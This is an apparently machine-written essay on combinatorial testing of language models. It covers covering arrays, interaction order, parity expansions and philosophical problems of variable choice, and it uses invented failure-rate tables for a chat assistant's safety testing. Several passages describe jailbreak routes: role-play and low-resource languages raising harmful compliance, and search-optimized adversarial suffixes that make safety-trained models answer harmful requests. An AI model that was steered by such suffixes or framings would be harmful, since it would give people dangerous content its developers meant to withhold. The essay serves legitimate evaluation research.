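# Interaction order and adversarially fragile language models

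## Testing by combinations, and failures that no listed condition describes

Combinatorial testing checks systems that have too many possible conditions of use to test them all. Testers list the conditions that might matter, give each one a few possible values, and build a small set of tests in which every pair of values, or every group of three or four, occurs at least once. The necessary group size depends on the interaction order, which is the number of conditions that must combine before the system fails. In the conventional software failures that engineers have studied, the interaction order has been low, at most about six, so fairly small test sets can find most faults.

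Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, also fail under combinations of ordinary conditions, and testers have begun to apply the same methods to them. But an automated search can also find strings of text that make a model give an answer its developers trained it to withhold. These strings usually look like gibberish, and nobody listing test conditions would have thought of them, so it is unclear what an interaction order means for such a model.

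### Sixteen cells

Suppose a company wants to know when its chat assistant gives harmful instructions instead of refusing. The testers vary four things: the language of the request (English or Swahili), whether the request asks the assistant to play a character, whether it is short or long, and whether the assistant has a web-search tool. Each of these is a *factor*, and the values it can take are its *levels*. The full list of factors and levels is the *factor model*, which defines the possible combinations, or cells. Four factors with two levels each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 cells. Two requests that agree on all four factors fall into the same cell, however much they differ in other ways.

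Role-play is a realistic choice. *Persistent Personas* (2025) compared models with and without an assigned character and found that, early in a conversation, the character made them more likely both to follow harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones. Researchers also use crossed tables of this kind. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) combined three chat models with three personas and four subject areas, and replayed the same 100 scripted dialogues under each model and persona, which produced 90,000 replies.

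A *full factorial experiment* tests every cell. The table below gives invented results for the example, as the number of unwanted answers per 100 harmful requests in each cell.

| | Short, no tool | Short, tool | Long, no tool | Long, tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no role-play | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| English, role-play | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Swahili, no role-play | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Swahili, role-play | 19 | 19 | 21 | 21 |

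Averaged over length and tool, role-play raises the failure rate from 2 to 6 in English and from 4 to 20 in Swahili. The *main effect* of role-play is the average of those two increases:

½ [(20 − 4) + (6 − 2)] = 10 percentage points.

The two increases are far from equal, though, and an average hides that. Half the difference between them measures the two-way *interaction* of role-play with language:

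½ [(20 − 4) − (6 − 2)] = 6 percentage points.

If role-play had added the same number of failures in both languages, the interaction would have been zero. Plain English requests produced 2 failures, role-play alone added 4, and Swahili alone added 2, so the separate effects add up to a forecast of 8 failures for the two together. The table has 20. The separate effects leave the excess of 12 unexplained, and this excess is twice the interaction only because the difference is halved by convention when calculating the interaction.

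That convention goes back to the statistician Frank Yates. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026), in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, trace the terms "factorial design" and "factorial experiment" to Yates and Ronald Fisher in 1935, and the practice to agricultural trials at Rothamsted, in England, from at least the 1840s. Fisher complained that varying one ingredient at a time shed "no light whatever" on interactions. Here, testers who tried Swahili alone and role-play alone would see rates of 4 and 6, and would have no reason to suspect that the combination has a rate of 20.

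A three-way interaction is calculated in the same way, as half the difference between a two-way interaction at one level of a third factor and the same interaction at the other level. In the invented table all the three-way interactions are zero, since a long request adds 2 failures everywhere and the tool adds none. With sixteen cells, the testers can estimate fifteen effects: four main effects, six two-way interactions, four three-way interactions and one four-way interaction. Real data are rarely this tidy, but interactions do appear in them. In *Persistent Personas*, models given a character drifted back towards the behaviour of the plain models as the conversation went on, so the effect of the character on refusals depended on the length of the conversation.

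### Five tests in place of sixteen

Four two-level factors give sixteen cells, which are few enough to test, but twenty such factors would give more than a million. If the testers only care whether some *pair* of levels causes trouble, they need far fewer tests, because each test contains several pairs at once. The four factors form six pairs, each with four combinations of levels, so there are 24 pairs of levels to check, and every test contains six of them.

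The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, gives a five-row table for exactly this case of four two-valued variables. With the factors of the example filled in, it reads:

| Test | Language | Role-play | Length | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | no | short | no |
| 2 | English | yes | long | yes |
| 3 | Swahili | no | long | yes |
| 4 | Swahili | yes | short | yes |
| 5 | Swahili | yes | long | no |

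For any two columns, all four combinations of their levels appear somewhere in the rows. Such a table is a *covering array*, the most common kind of combinatorial test suite according to *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026). Its strength, written *t*, is the size of the column groups it covers. Here *t* = 2, and testers call it a pairwise array. Four tests would contain 24 pairs, just enough if none repeated, but NIST cites a proof that the minimum is five tests. Covering every group of three columns takes eight.

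The saving grows with the number of factors. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) give a set of thirteen tests that covers every three-way combination of ten two-level factors, where a full factorial would take 1,024. The number of tests needed to cover every combination of *t* factors is proportional to *v*ᵗ log *n*, for *n* factors with *v* levels each. It therefore grows slowly with extra factors but quickly with extra levels or larger groups, so testers want to know the interaction order before they begin.

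Many test suites are built without any such design, but we can still measure how much they cover. Their *t-way coverage* is the number of different combinations of levels of *t* factors that appear in the suite, divided by the number that could appear. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, work through a suite of four tests on four two-valued variables that contains 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, a two-way coverage of 79%. If their variables stand for language, role-play, length and tool, in that order, one of the five missing pairs is Swahili with role-play, so the suite would miss the only serious problem in the invented table. The covering array includes that pair in tests 4 and 5.

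The array cannot replace the factorial analysis. Five failure rates are too few to estimate eleven unknowns (an overall average, four main effects and six two-way interactions). The array shows that something in test 4 or test 5 goes wrong, but finding out which levels are responsible takes further tests. The method also presumes that low-order interactions trigger most failures, as *TestifAI* (2026), a study of testing for deep learning, points out. A fault that needed all four factors at particular levels would occur in only one of the sixteen cells, and five tests would probably miss it.

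### Tokens, and strings found by search

A language model reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are items from a fixed vocabulary of common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks and single characters. The model uses the sequence so far to compute the probability that each item in the vocabulary comes next, and it builds an answer one token at a time. Refusals and harmful answers are both sequences of tokens, so anyone with a copy of the model can calculate how probable a particular answer is after a particular request.

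This gives an automated search a target. A program changes tokens attached to a request to raise the probability of an unwanted answer. A successful search produces an *optimized suffix*, a string of tokens that makes the model fail when appended to a request. The basic search doesn't favour grammar or sense, so the string usually reads as nonsense, though the definition doesn't require this. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) describes the strings from earlier work as ungrammatical, irregular and easy to detect with simple heuristics, and aims to generate natural-sounding ones.

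The idea predates chat assistants. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues defined a universal trigger as a sequence of tokens that produces a specific prediction when joined to any input from a dataset. In one test, on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, triggers cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on the examples where it does. The triggers also transferred to models other than those used to find them. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues searched for a single suffix that would make a safety-trained chat model comply with whatever request came before it. They also reported some transfer, including to models whose internals they could not inspect. Both papers are old by the standards of the field, and they don't show how well such suffixes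 work on current models.

### A table with no failures in it

The company in the example retrains its assistant, repeats the full experiment, and finds no unwanted answers in any of the sixteen cells. All fifteen effects are now zero. Two-way coverage is 100%, and so is four-way coverage, the highest order possible with four factors.

A request from the first cell is short, in English, and without role-play or the tool. It still fits that description after someone appends an optimized suffix, so it stays in the same cell. The same can be done in the other fifteen cells. Every cell may therefore contain an input that makes the assistant fail, even though the table records no failures. The table cannot show whether every cell does, because that depends on the particular model. For example, a suffix found with English requests might not work on Swahili ones, and someone would have to search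 again.

The gap exists because a cell is a set of texts and testers run only a few of them. Each exact input they write or generate for a cell is one *realization* of its levels. With a vocabulary of, say, 50,000 tokens, each request has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token endings. Testers can normally ignore this because the requests they leave out resemble the ones they try, so a hundred can fairly represent the rest. That reasoning doesn't hold for a string that a search selected because it makes the model fail.

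The testers could add a fifth factor, "strange ending: absent or present", but "present" would cover all 10⁴⁷ endings, and a tester who tried a handful at random would most likely see no effect. To make the factor useful, they would need a string that works, and they would know one only after seeing the model fail. Language and role-play, by contrast, are *named factors*, meaning that a person could list and describe them beforehand.

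Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, report a similar objection about image classifiers. Li and colleagues had argued that dividing inputs into discrete levels creates a space where natural inputs are sparse and adversarial ones abundant. They also claimed that coverage has no correlation with error on natural inputs. Cody and colleagues offer contrary evidence on this second point. They trained a classifier on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. As the rotation increased, accuracy fell from 99% to 17%, and the share of level pairs in the upright images that were absent from the rotated ones rose from 0 to 28%. However, the correlation depended on a single factor, the region in which an image landed on a map computed by another neural network. Initial experiments with the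 same digits and classifier but without that factor showed no correlation.

An estimated interaction order may describe the table of test conditions rather than the model. Wan and Wang (2026) show how much the table can contribute in *M3-Test*, which tests models that answer questions about pictures. They damaged the picture in five ways (blur, noise and so on) and the wording of the question in five ways (typing errors, odd capitals and so on), each at four strengths, and ran all 20 × 20 = 400 combinations for every question. If the damaged picture is one factor and the damaged wording another, complete two-way coverage requires all 400 tests. If the kind and strength of each damage count as separate factors, there are four factors, and 25 tests give complete two-way coverage. "The factorization determines the guarantee," they write. The 25-test arrays caught only 53 to 57% of the questions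 that a Qwen model answered correctly under each kind of damage alone but got wrong under some combination.

A language model can pass every test in a table and still fail on other inputs. NIST says that for conventional software, testing all four-way to six-way combinations is, within reason, "effectively exhaustive". According to the same guidance, a covering array will exercise every branch of a program's code if testers have divided the input values properly. The chat assistant does not meet that condition, because dividing texts into English and Swahili, short and long, puts texts that pass and texts that fail into the same cell. A pass can also mislead when all the failures lie among combinations that the testers listed. Wan and Wang took questions that the Qwen models had answered correctly under each kind of damage alone and under all 25 combinations at maximum strength. The models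 still failed on between 11 and 14% of these questions at some milder setting among the 400, which a tester might have thought safe to skip.

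## Three quantities called interaction order

In the factorial analysis of the invented table, the interaction order was the number of factors in an interaction term. In the software studies, it was the number of conditions that must combine before a program fails. Testers also use the phrase when they choose the strength of a covering array. These three numbers can differ widely even for one fixed factor model. In a small example below, half of all cells fail and no interaction term has more than two factors, yet a test suite can contain every pair of levels and miss every failure. (Work on image networks uses "order" in another sense again, for the amount of context around two interacting patches, which comes up later with tokens.)

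### Effect order

Write +1 for Swahili, role-play, a long request and the tool, and −1 for the other level of each factor. Let L stand for language, R for role-play, N for length and T for the tool. One formula then gives all sixteen failure rates in the invented table:

failures per 100 = 8 + 4L + 5R + 3LR + N.

A long Swahili request with role-play gives 8 + 4 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 21, and a short English one without role-play gives 8 − 4 − 5 + 3 − 1 = 1. The tool has no effect, so T does not appear.

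The product LR is +1 when the two signs agree and −1 when they differ, so its value depends only on whether the number of minus signs is even or odd. Such a product is a *parity term*. O'Donnell (2021), in the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, proves that every function of *n* two-level factors is a sum of parity terms in exactly one way:

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) · x_S, summed over all 2ⁿ sets S of factors.

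Here x_S is the product of the signs of the factors in S, and f̂(S) is the coefficient of that term. The empty set supplies the constant, which is the average outcome. To find any coefficient, multiply the outcome in each cell by the parity term and take the average:

f̂(S) = average over all 2ⁿ cells of f(x) · x_S.

The four rows of the invented table have average rates of 2, 6, 4 and 20, so the coefficient of LR is (2 − 6 − 4 + 20)/4 = 3, half the interaction of 6 percentage points calculated earlier. The coefficient of R, 5, is also half the main effect of 10, because moving from −1 to +1 changes the formula by twice the coefficient. With twenty factors there are 1,048,576 coefficients, and a fast method that O'Donnell describes finds them all with about 21 million additions and subtractions. That takes little computing, but someone has to supply an outcome for every cell.

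The parity terms are uncorrelated over the full set of cells, so the variance of the outcome is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant. In the example, this is 16 + 25 + 9 + 1 = 51. The main effects account for 42 of the 51, or 82%, and the interaction between language and role-play accounts for the rest.

"Effect order" can mean either exact degree or concentration. The *exact degree* is the number of factors in the largest term with a nonzero coefficient, which is two in this example. Equivalently, a function has degree at most *k* when it is a weighted sum of functions that each depend on at most *k* factors. *Concentration* measures how much variance the low-order terms carry. O'Donnell calls a function ε-concentrated on degree up to *k* if the squared coefficients of all terms with more than *k* factors add up to at most ε. A coefficient of one in a million counts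 as much as any other nonzero coefficient towards the exact degree, but adds only a millionth of a millionth to the variance.

### Failure-triggering combinations

In its other meaning, order is the number of parameter values it takes to trigger a failure. According to one bug report, a medical ventilator could fail when its altitude setting was 0 metres and it was delivering less than 2.2 litres a minute. Fögen and Lichter, in *A Case Study on Robustness Fault Characteristics for Combinatorial Testing*, use this as an example of a failure whose "dimension" is two. More precisely, a *failure-triggering combination* is a set of levels that produces the failure whatever the levels of the other factors, and that no longer guarantees the failure if any level is removed.

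This definition requires each cell to either pass or fail. The chat assistant's results are failure rates, so its testers must first choose a threshold, and the order depends on their choice. If a cell fails at 10 or more unwanted answers per 100, the failing cells are exactly those with both Swahili and role-play, a combination of size two. If a cell fails at 5 or more, ten of the sixteen cells fail. The triggering combinations are then role-play alone, of size one, and Swahili with a long request, of size two.

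The exact degree under the lower threshold is three, which is larger than the size of either triggering combination. If *r*, *s* and *l* equal 1 when role-play, Swahili and long are present, respectively, and 0 otherwise, the failing cells are those where *r* + *sl* − *rsl* equals 1. The last term prevents double-counting of cells that fail for both reasons, and its three factors make the degree three. Similarly, a system that fails whenever any one of twenty levels is present has triggering combinations of size one but an exact degree of twenty.

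The mismatch can also run the other way. One of O'Donnell's exercises uses a function due to Ambainis that checks whether four bits are in sorted order. For the chat assistant, it would mean reading the four signs in the order L, R, N, T and failing whenever the sign changes at most once. Eight cells fail, and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass) is

½ + ¼(LR + RN + NT − LT).

The formula's interactions are all two-way, but every combination that triggers a failure has three levels. For example, the combination of English, no role-play and short fails whether the tool is present or absent. A tester who saw only two-way terms might run a pairwise suite. The eight passing cells together contain all 24 pairs of levels, so a suite of only those cells would reach 100% two-way coverage without finding a failure.

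### Covering strength

Testers choose the strength of a covering array, and Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) give the standard justification for that choice in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*. They argue that if combinations of *n* or fewer parameters can trigger every fault in a system, then testing all *n*-way combinations is effectively equivalent to exhaustive testing. They limit this claim to variables with a small set of discrete values, and to software whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events.

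In Jin, Shi and Tsuchiya's (2021) version of the formal model behind the statement, a test fails exactly when it contains at least one faulty combination. Under that assumption, the strength needed to guarantee a failing test equals the size of the smallest combination that triggers a failure. To see why, suppose the testers run every cell that passes and no others. If their suite lacks some combination of *t* levels, then every cell with that combination fails, so those *t* levels are enough to trigger a failure. If it lacks none, it is a covering array of strength *t* with no failing tests. A covering array of strength *t* is therefore certain to include a failing test only if some *t* levels are enough to trigger one, and in that case it always does. To be sure of covering every failure-triggering combination, the testers need a strength equal to the size of the largest.

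The difference matters when there is more than one fault. With the threshold at 5 per 100, two tests are enough to try both levels of every factor. One of them will fail because of role-play, but neither has to combine Swahili with a long request.

A test can also include a combination without exercising it. Fögen and Lichter describe a checkout service with two payment types, two delivery types and order totals of 1 or 500 dollars. Four tests cover all pairs of values. But if the service rejects orders below 25 dollars, the two tests with a one-dollar total stop at an error message. Payment by bill with standard delivery occurs only in one of those two tests, so the suite never checks whether that combination works.

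Designs that also identify the faulty levels need more tests. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a shopping application has 72 possible combinations of settings. Thirteen tests cover every pair of settings, but locating a single faulty pair takes 19. A stricter design with 24 tests also keeps testers from clearing a faulty pair by mistake when there are more faults than they assumed.

### One failing cell among twenty factors

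If there are twenty two-level factors and the assistant fails in exactly one cell, the failure rate is 1 in 1,048,576. The triggering combination has size twenty, because changing any one level makes the failure disappear.

To write the parity expansion of this outcome, let aᵢ be the sign of factor *i* in the failing cell. The expression (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2 equals 1 when factor *i* has that sign and 0 when it doesn't, so the product of all twenty expressions is 1 in the failing cell and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying it out gives every possible parity term once, with a coefficient of either +2⁻²⁰ or −2⁻²⁰. The twenty-way interaction is therefore the same size as each main effect. All 1,048,575 non-constant terms contribute equally to the variance, so the 210 main effects and two-way interactions together account for 0.02% of it. About 74% comes from terms with eight to twelve factors, because most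 sets of factors have a size in that range.

A pairwise array for twenty factors can be tiny. Choi, Kim and Oh (2011), in *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays*, credit Rényi, Katona, and Kleitman and Spencer with solving this case completely. The largest number of two-level factors that *m* tests can cover at strength two is

C(m − 1, ⌊m/2⌋ − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Seven tests can handle at most C(6, 2) = 15 factors, and eight can handle C(7, 3) = 35, so twenty factors need eight tests. (For four factors the formula gives five tests, as in the earlier table.)

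We can build the array by hand. In the first test, every factor is +1. In the other seven, each factor is +1 in three tests and −1 in four, with a different set of three for each factor. There are 35 such sets, and we need twenty. Any two factors are both +1 in the first test. Since their sets differ, each factor is +1 in some test where the other is −1. The two sets together include at most six of the seven tests, so both factors are −1 in at least one.

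These eight tests contain all 760 pairs of levels, but they find the failure only if one of them is the failing cell. If the testers randomly choose which level of each factor to call +1, the chance of that is 8 in 1,048,576, or 1 in 131,072.

Raising the strength to eighteen or nineteen takes hundreds of thousands of tests and can still miss the failure. Choi and colleagues cite a result of Johnson and Entringer that an array of strength eighteen for twenty factors needs at least 349,525 tests. The 524,288 cells with an even number of minus signs form an array of strength nineteen, because whatever signs we choose for nineteen of the factors, one sign of the twentieth makes the number even. If the failing cell has an odd number of minus signs, these tests all miss the failure. Only strength twenty, which means running every cell, is certain to find it.

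### Changing one outcome

The exact degree is extremely sensitive to single cells. Code each failure as 1 and each pass as 0, and consider the coefficient of the term that contains all *n* factors. That parity term is +1 in cells with an even number of minus signs and −1 in cells with an odd number. If E of the failing cells have an even number and O have an odd number, then

top coefficient = (E − O)/2ⁿ.

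If the exact degree is less than *n*, the top coefficient is zero, so E = O. Switching the outcome in any one cell between pass and fail changes either E or O by one and leaves the other the same, so they are no longer equal. The top coefficient becomes +1/2ⁿ or −1/2ⁿ, and the degree becomes *n*. The same argument works for failure rates, where changing the rate in one cell by *c* changes the top coefficient by ±*c*/2ⁿ.

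According to an exercise in O'Donnell, every coefficient is nonzero if the number of failing cells is odd. Each coefficient is a sum of +1s and −1s, one for each failing cell, divided by 2ⁿ, and an odd number of these cannot sum to zero. Testers could therefore run all but one of the million cells and still not know the exact degree. If the +1s and −1s for the top coefficient cancel so far, a pass in the last cell leaves the degree below twenty and a failure raises it to twenty.

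Concentration hardly changes at all. Suppose the assistant fails whenever role-play is on, which is half of the cells. The outcome is ½ + ½R, with exact degree one. Now add one failing cell in which role-play is off. The exact degree jumps to twenty. The old formula is still right in every cell but one, so its average squared error is 2⁻²⁰, while the variance of the outcome is almost exactly ¼. The share of the variance that the formula accounts for, its R², is about

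1 − 2⁻²⁰/¼ = 1 − 4/1,048,576 ≈ 0.999996.

One fault can also change how many levels appear to be needed to trigger another. Nineteen levels are enough to trigger the added failure, because the assistant fails with role-play on anyway. If the developers fix the role-play failures but leave the odd cell alone, its triggering combination grows to twenty levels.

The table compares the examples. A reader who knew only one of its last three columns could not work out the other two.

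| The assistant fails with | Share of cells failing | Exact degree | Variance in terms of one or two factors | Sizes of triggering combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili and role-play | 1/4 | 2 | 100% | 2 |
| Role-play, or Swahili and a long request | 5/8 | 3 | 93% | 1 and 2 |
| At most one change of sign (four factors) | 1/2 | 2 | 100% | 3 |
| One cell of twenty factors | 1/1,048,576 | 20 | 0.02% | 20 |
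| Role-play, or one other cell of twenty factors | just over 1/2 | 20 | 99.9996% | 1 and 19 |

### From a fitted formula to a coverage claim

A factorial experiment that covers every cell, with outcomes free of noise, gives every coefficient exactly, including the highest-order one. With twenty factors, testers will normally run a sample of cells and estimate the 211 coefficients of order two or less. If they choose 10,000 cells at random from the last system in the table, the typical error in most coefficients is about 0.007, while the coefficients that the odd cell adds are about 0.000001. The sample can show concentration, but reducing the error to the size of those added coefficients would take some 550 billion random tests, roughly half a million times the number of cells.

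O'Donnell gives a theorem on how well testers can predict outcomes when the squared coefficients are concentrated at low degrees. If at most ε/2 of their total lies above degree *k*, an algorithm can estimate the coefficients up to degree *k* from random examples and use them to predict outcomes. With high probability, its predictions are wrong in at most a share ε of the cells. The theorem doesn't limit how bad the failures in that share may be. For the system with role-play and one odd cell, a rule that predicted failure under role-play and a pass otherwise would be wrong only in the one cell in a million that the testers didn't know about.

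Interpretability researchers measure language models in this way. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) hide random selections of words in a single input and record how an output score changes. Each word is a factor with two levels, visible or hidden, and the coefficients are those of the parity expansion. They report that, for a film-review classifier and an image-captioning task, about 200 coefficients are enough to match the accuracy of their fuller fits. They check each fit by computing its R² on 1,000 random maskings. The reviews have at least 256 words, so each allows more than 10⁷⁷ maskings. This test is sensible for a method meant to explain which words usually matter, but it would almost certainly miss a single masking with an extreme output.

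Knowing the exact degree would be far more useful to testers. If they knew it was at most *k*, they could use another of O'Donnell's theorems to recover the outcome in every cell from random examples, without error. But a low exact degree is implausible for a system that rarely fails. O'Donnell proves that a function of degree at most *k* is either zero everywhere or nonzero in at least a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the cells. An assistant whose pass/fail outcome had degree two would therefore fail in at least a quarter of the cells or in none. Twenty random tests would miss failures that common only 0.3% of the time, so testers wouldn't need a covering array. An assistant that fails in one cell in a thousand must have an exact degree of at least ten.

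A good low-order fit sets a minimum size for the triggering combinations it misses. Suppose half the cells fail and a fit has an R² of 0.99 over all cells, so that its average squared error is 0.01 × ¼ = 0.0025. A combination of *d* levels occupies a share 2⁻ᵈ of the cells, and the true outcome in each of them is 1. If the fit predicts less than ½ in all of them, its squared error in each is at least ¼. Then 2⁻ᵈ/4 can be no more than 0.0025, so *d* must be at least seven. The fit could still miss combinations of seven or more levels.

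A coverage claim requires that no triggering combination have more levels than the strength of the array. Fögen and Lichter point out that testers cannot determine this upper limit for a new system beforehand, because they don't yet know its faults. They have to take it from records of how other systems failed.

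## How the order changes when the factors are redescribed

Records of past failures can supply an upper limit on the interaction order for a new system only if testers count conditions the same way each time, and there is more than one way to count them. Suppose the company puts standing instructions ahead of every conversation, and its testers vary whether those instructions and the user's request are in English or Swahili. Suppose also that the assistant fails whenever exactly one of the two is in Swahili. From the same results, a tester who lists the two languages as separate factors will report a two-way interaction, while a colleague who lists "the languages differ" as a factor will report a main effect.

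Cases like this support an argument that interaction order is an artefact of description:

1. Nobody can count the order of an interaction without a factor model.
2. Testers can describe the same inputs with different factor models, and translate between them without losing anything.
3. The same failures can have a different order in each factor model.
4. None of these factor models is the correct one.

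The order reflects the tester's choice of terms, rather than a property of the assistant, if three claims are true: order can be defined only relative to a factor model, it changes when the factors are redescribed, and no factor model is the correct one. The first claim follows from the definitions of order. Algebra settles the second, and the answer depends on the kind of redescription. Philosophers have argued over versions of the third for decades.

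### Changes that leave the maximum order alone

Write Q for the language of the request and I for the language of the instructions, with +1 for Swahili and −1 for English. The product QI is −1 when the languages differ, so the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass) is

½ − ½QI.

There are no main effects here. Swahili requests fail half the time, depending on the instructions, and so do English ones.

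If a tester codes Swahili requests as −1 instead, the formula becomes ½ + ½QI, which is still a pure two-way interaction. Swapping a factor's signs changes the signs of some coefficients but not their sizes. Similarly, if a tester renames or reorders the languages in a ten-language factor, anything that depended on *k* factors still depends on the same *k* factors.

Changing how common the levels are has a larger effect. Suppose 10% of requests are in Swahili and, independently, so are 10% of instructions. An English request now fails 10% of the time, when the instructions are in Swahili, while a Swahili request fails 90% of the time. Each factor now has a large main effect. Together, the two main effects account for 78% of the variance in outcomes, and the interaction, which previously accounted for all of it, accounts for 22%.

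The maximum order is still two, because adding an effect of the request to an effect of the instructions cannot reproduce all four outcomes. The exact degree depends only on which outcomes such sums can reproduce, so changing the weights does not affect it as long as every level has a nonzero weight. Concentration does depend on the weights, so a finding that main effects explain most failures in a balanced experiment may not hold for the mix of requests that users send.

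### A change that moves it

The table shows the original assistant and a second one, which fails whenever its instructions are in Swahili.

| Request | Instructions | Do the languages differ? | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | no | pass | pass |
| English | Swahili | yes | fail | fail |
| Swahili | English | yes | fail | pass |
| Swahili | Swahili | no | pass | fail |

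Let D be +1 when the languages differ and −1 when they match, so that D = −QI. The request language and D together determine the language of the instructions, because I = −QD. Q and D therefore identify the four rows just as well as Q and I do.

| | Factors Q and I | Factors Q and D |
|---|---|---|
| Fails when the languages differ | ½ − ½QI, order two | ½ + ½D, order one |
| Fails when the instructions are in Swahili | ½ + ½I, order one | ½ − ½QD, order two |

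The recoding simplifies one assistant but complicates the other, and it changes what testers will find with a small test suite. With Q and I as factors, one test entirely in English and one entirely in Swahili cover every level, and the first assistant passes both. With Q and D as factors, testers could cover every level with an English request and a Swahili request, both under Swahili instructions. They would catch the failure caused by mismatched languages but would never run the assistant with English instructions.

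Listing all three factors still leaves the order ambiguous. Four of the eight combinations of levels are impossible, so the first assistant has two correct formulas, ½ + ½D and ½ − ½QI, which agree on every request that can occur. The theorem that each function has only one parity expansion doesn't apply here, because it assumes that all combinations are possible.

Real factor models leave the same kind of choice. In one case from Wan and Wang, a Qwen model correctly answered "Black" when they slightly blurred the picture or replaced some letters of the question with lookalike characters, but it answered "Brown" when they did both. Only four of the 400 combinations failed for this question, and all four combined blur with lookalikes. In the two-factor description of this experiment, the triggering combinations have two levels. In the four-factor description, which separates the kind of change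 from its strength, they have three or four. Two of those levels are not enough to trigger a failure, because any two occur together in at least 16 of the 400 tests and only four tests failed.

### Whether one description is better than another

In 1974 the philosopher David Miller used the same recoding against a theory of truthlikeness, the idea that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. Pavel Tichý had proposed counting the basic conditions that a theory gets wrong. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the example, the weather is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of cold, rainy and windy makes one error; cold, dry and windy makes two; and cold, dry and still makes three. The example then defines "minnesotan" as hot if and only if rainy, and "arizonan" as hot if and only if windy. With hot, minnesotan and arizonan as the basic conditions, the same forecasts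 make three, two and one errors, respectively.

"Minnesotan" combines heat and rain in the same way that "the languages match" combines the languages of the request and the instructions. We can't dismiss "minnesotan" as a compound of simpler terms, because we can just as well define "rainy" in terms of "hot" and "minnesotan". Weather is rainy exactly when it is both hot and minnesotan, or neither.

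Nelson Goodman had made this point about colours in the 1950s. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or blue and nobody has. "Bleen" swaps the colours. *Goodman’s new riddle of induction* explains that we can define green from grue and bleen just as we defined grue and bleen from green and blue. All the emeralds observed so far are both green and grue, but if we predict that the next one will also be grue, we are predicting that it will be blue.

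Testers make predictions of this kind whenever they run a few requests from a cell and draw a conclusion about the rest. Suppose someone calls a request "tame" if it has been run and has no optimized suffix, or has not been run and has one. Every tame request run so far has passed. Nobody would conclude that the remaining tame requests will pass, since all of them have an optimized suffix, yet the test record fits that conclusion as well as it fits the conclusion that the remaining requests without a suffix will pass. Goodman answered that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have a long record of making predictions with it and none with "grue". Entrenchment would rule out "tame", but it helps less with a new kind of system, for which few descriptions have such a record.

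The encyclopedia describes two replies to Miller that are still viable. The first is that some predicates "carve reality at the joints" and others do not. In David Armstrong's version, science has to discover which. The entry points out that we might not have to wait for science to finish before measuring closeness to the truth, because earlier evidence could favour some predicates, for example by indicating that they enter into genuine causal relations. The second reply denies that the two vocabularies express the same possibilities. A set of possibilities has a structure, in which some are neighbours, and the cold, rainy and windy day is one step from the truth in one structure and three steps in the other. Raclavský (2007), in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude (Against Miller's Translation Invariance Demand)*, defends Tichý in a related way, by counting errors over the concepts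 that a theory's expressions signify rather than the expressions themselves.

Denying the translation seems a poor option for testers, because the four cells contain the same texts whether the factors are listed as Q and I or as Q and D. Anyone can send those texts to the assistant and compare the answers. The idea that some predicates are better than others is more useful, and philosophers of causation have tried to say what makes a variable better.

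In medicine, total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds with different effects on heart disease. Casini and colleagues (2021) call it a classic example of a badly chosen variable. Raising the total has no definite effect, because the result depends on which kind goes up. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* notes that this ambiguity remains even without confounding or random error. The factor "the languages differ" could have the same defect, because a tester can make it true with either a Swahili request or Swahili instructions. If the failure rate were 30% one way and 2% the other, the factor would have no single effect. In the invented example, the failure rate is 100% both ways, so the factor does have a single effect.

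In 2016, James Woodward set out seven criteria for choosing variables, which Rice (2024) lists in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*. Good variables are, among other things, clear targets for intervention, have unambiguous effects, can change independently of one another, and take part in relationships that stay stable when background conditions change. Woodward defends these criteria as means to causal explanation. Rice objects that scientists also build models for other purposes, and that the available measurements and methods restrict the choice first. On this view, a chosen variable is at most the best of those available.

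Requiring that the factors can be changed independently rules out listing Q, I and D together, since any two fix the third. It doesn't favor either pair, because within each one a tester can hold one factor fixed and change the other. But the company writes the instructions and the user writes the request, so Q and I each correspond to something that one party controls, while changing Q with D fixed means rewriting both texts. This is a practical reason to prefer Q and I, based on how people use the assistant and not on its pattern of failures.

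For some systems, even intervention may not determine which set of variables to choose. Peter Spirtes found two sets of variables that describe one causal system equally well and translate into each other. In *Green and grue causal variables*, Eberhardt (2016) extends this result to linear structural equation models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. He takes Spirtes's result to suggest that there is no "correct" set of variables, and asks how far the ability to intervene, or a preference for simple systems, could help to choose one.

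### The limit that rarity sets

Testers who could choose any factors at all could give almost any failure a low order, but a simple counting argument restricts them. Suppose every factor has *v* equally common levels and the factors vary independently. Fixing the level of one factor leaves 1/*v* of all inputs, and fixing the levels of *t* factors leaves *v*⁻ᵗ. Every input that contains a triggering combination fails, so the combination cannot cover more inputs than the failures do. If failures make up a share *p* of all inputs, then

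v⁻ᵗ ≤ p, which means t ≥ log_v(1/p).

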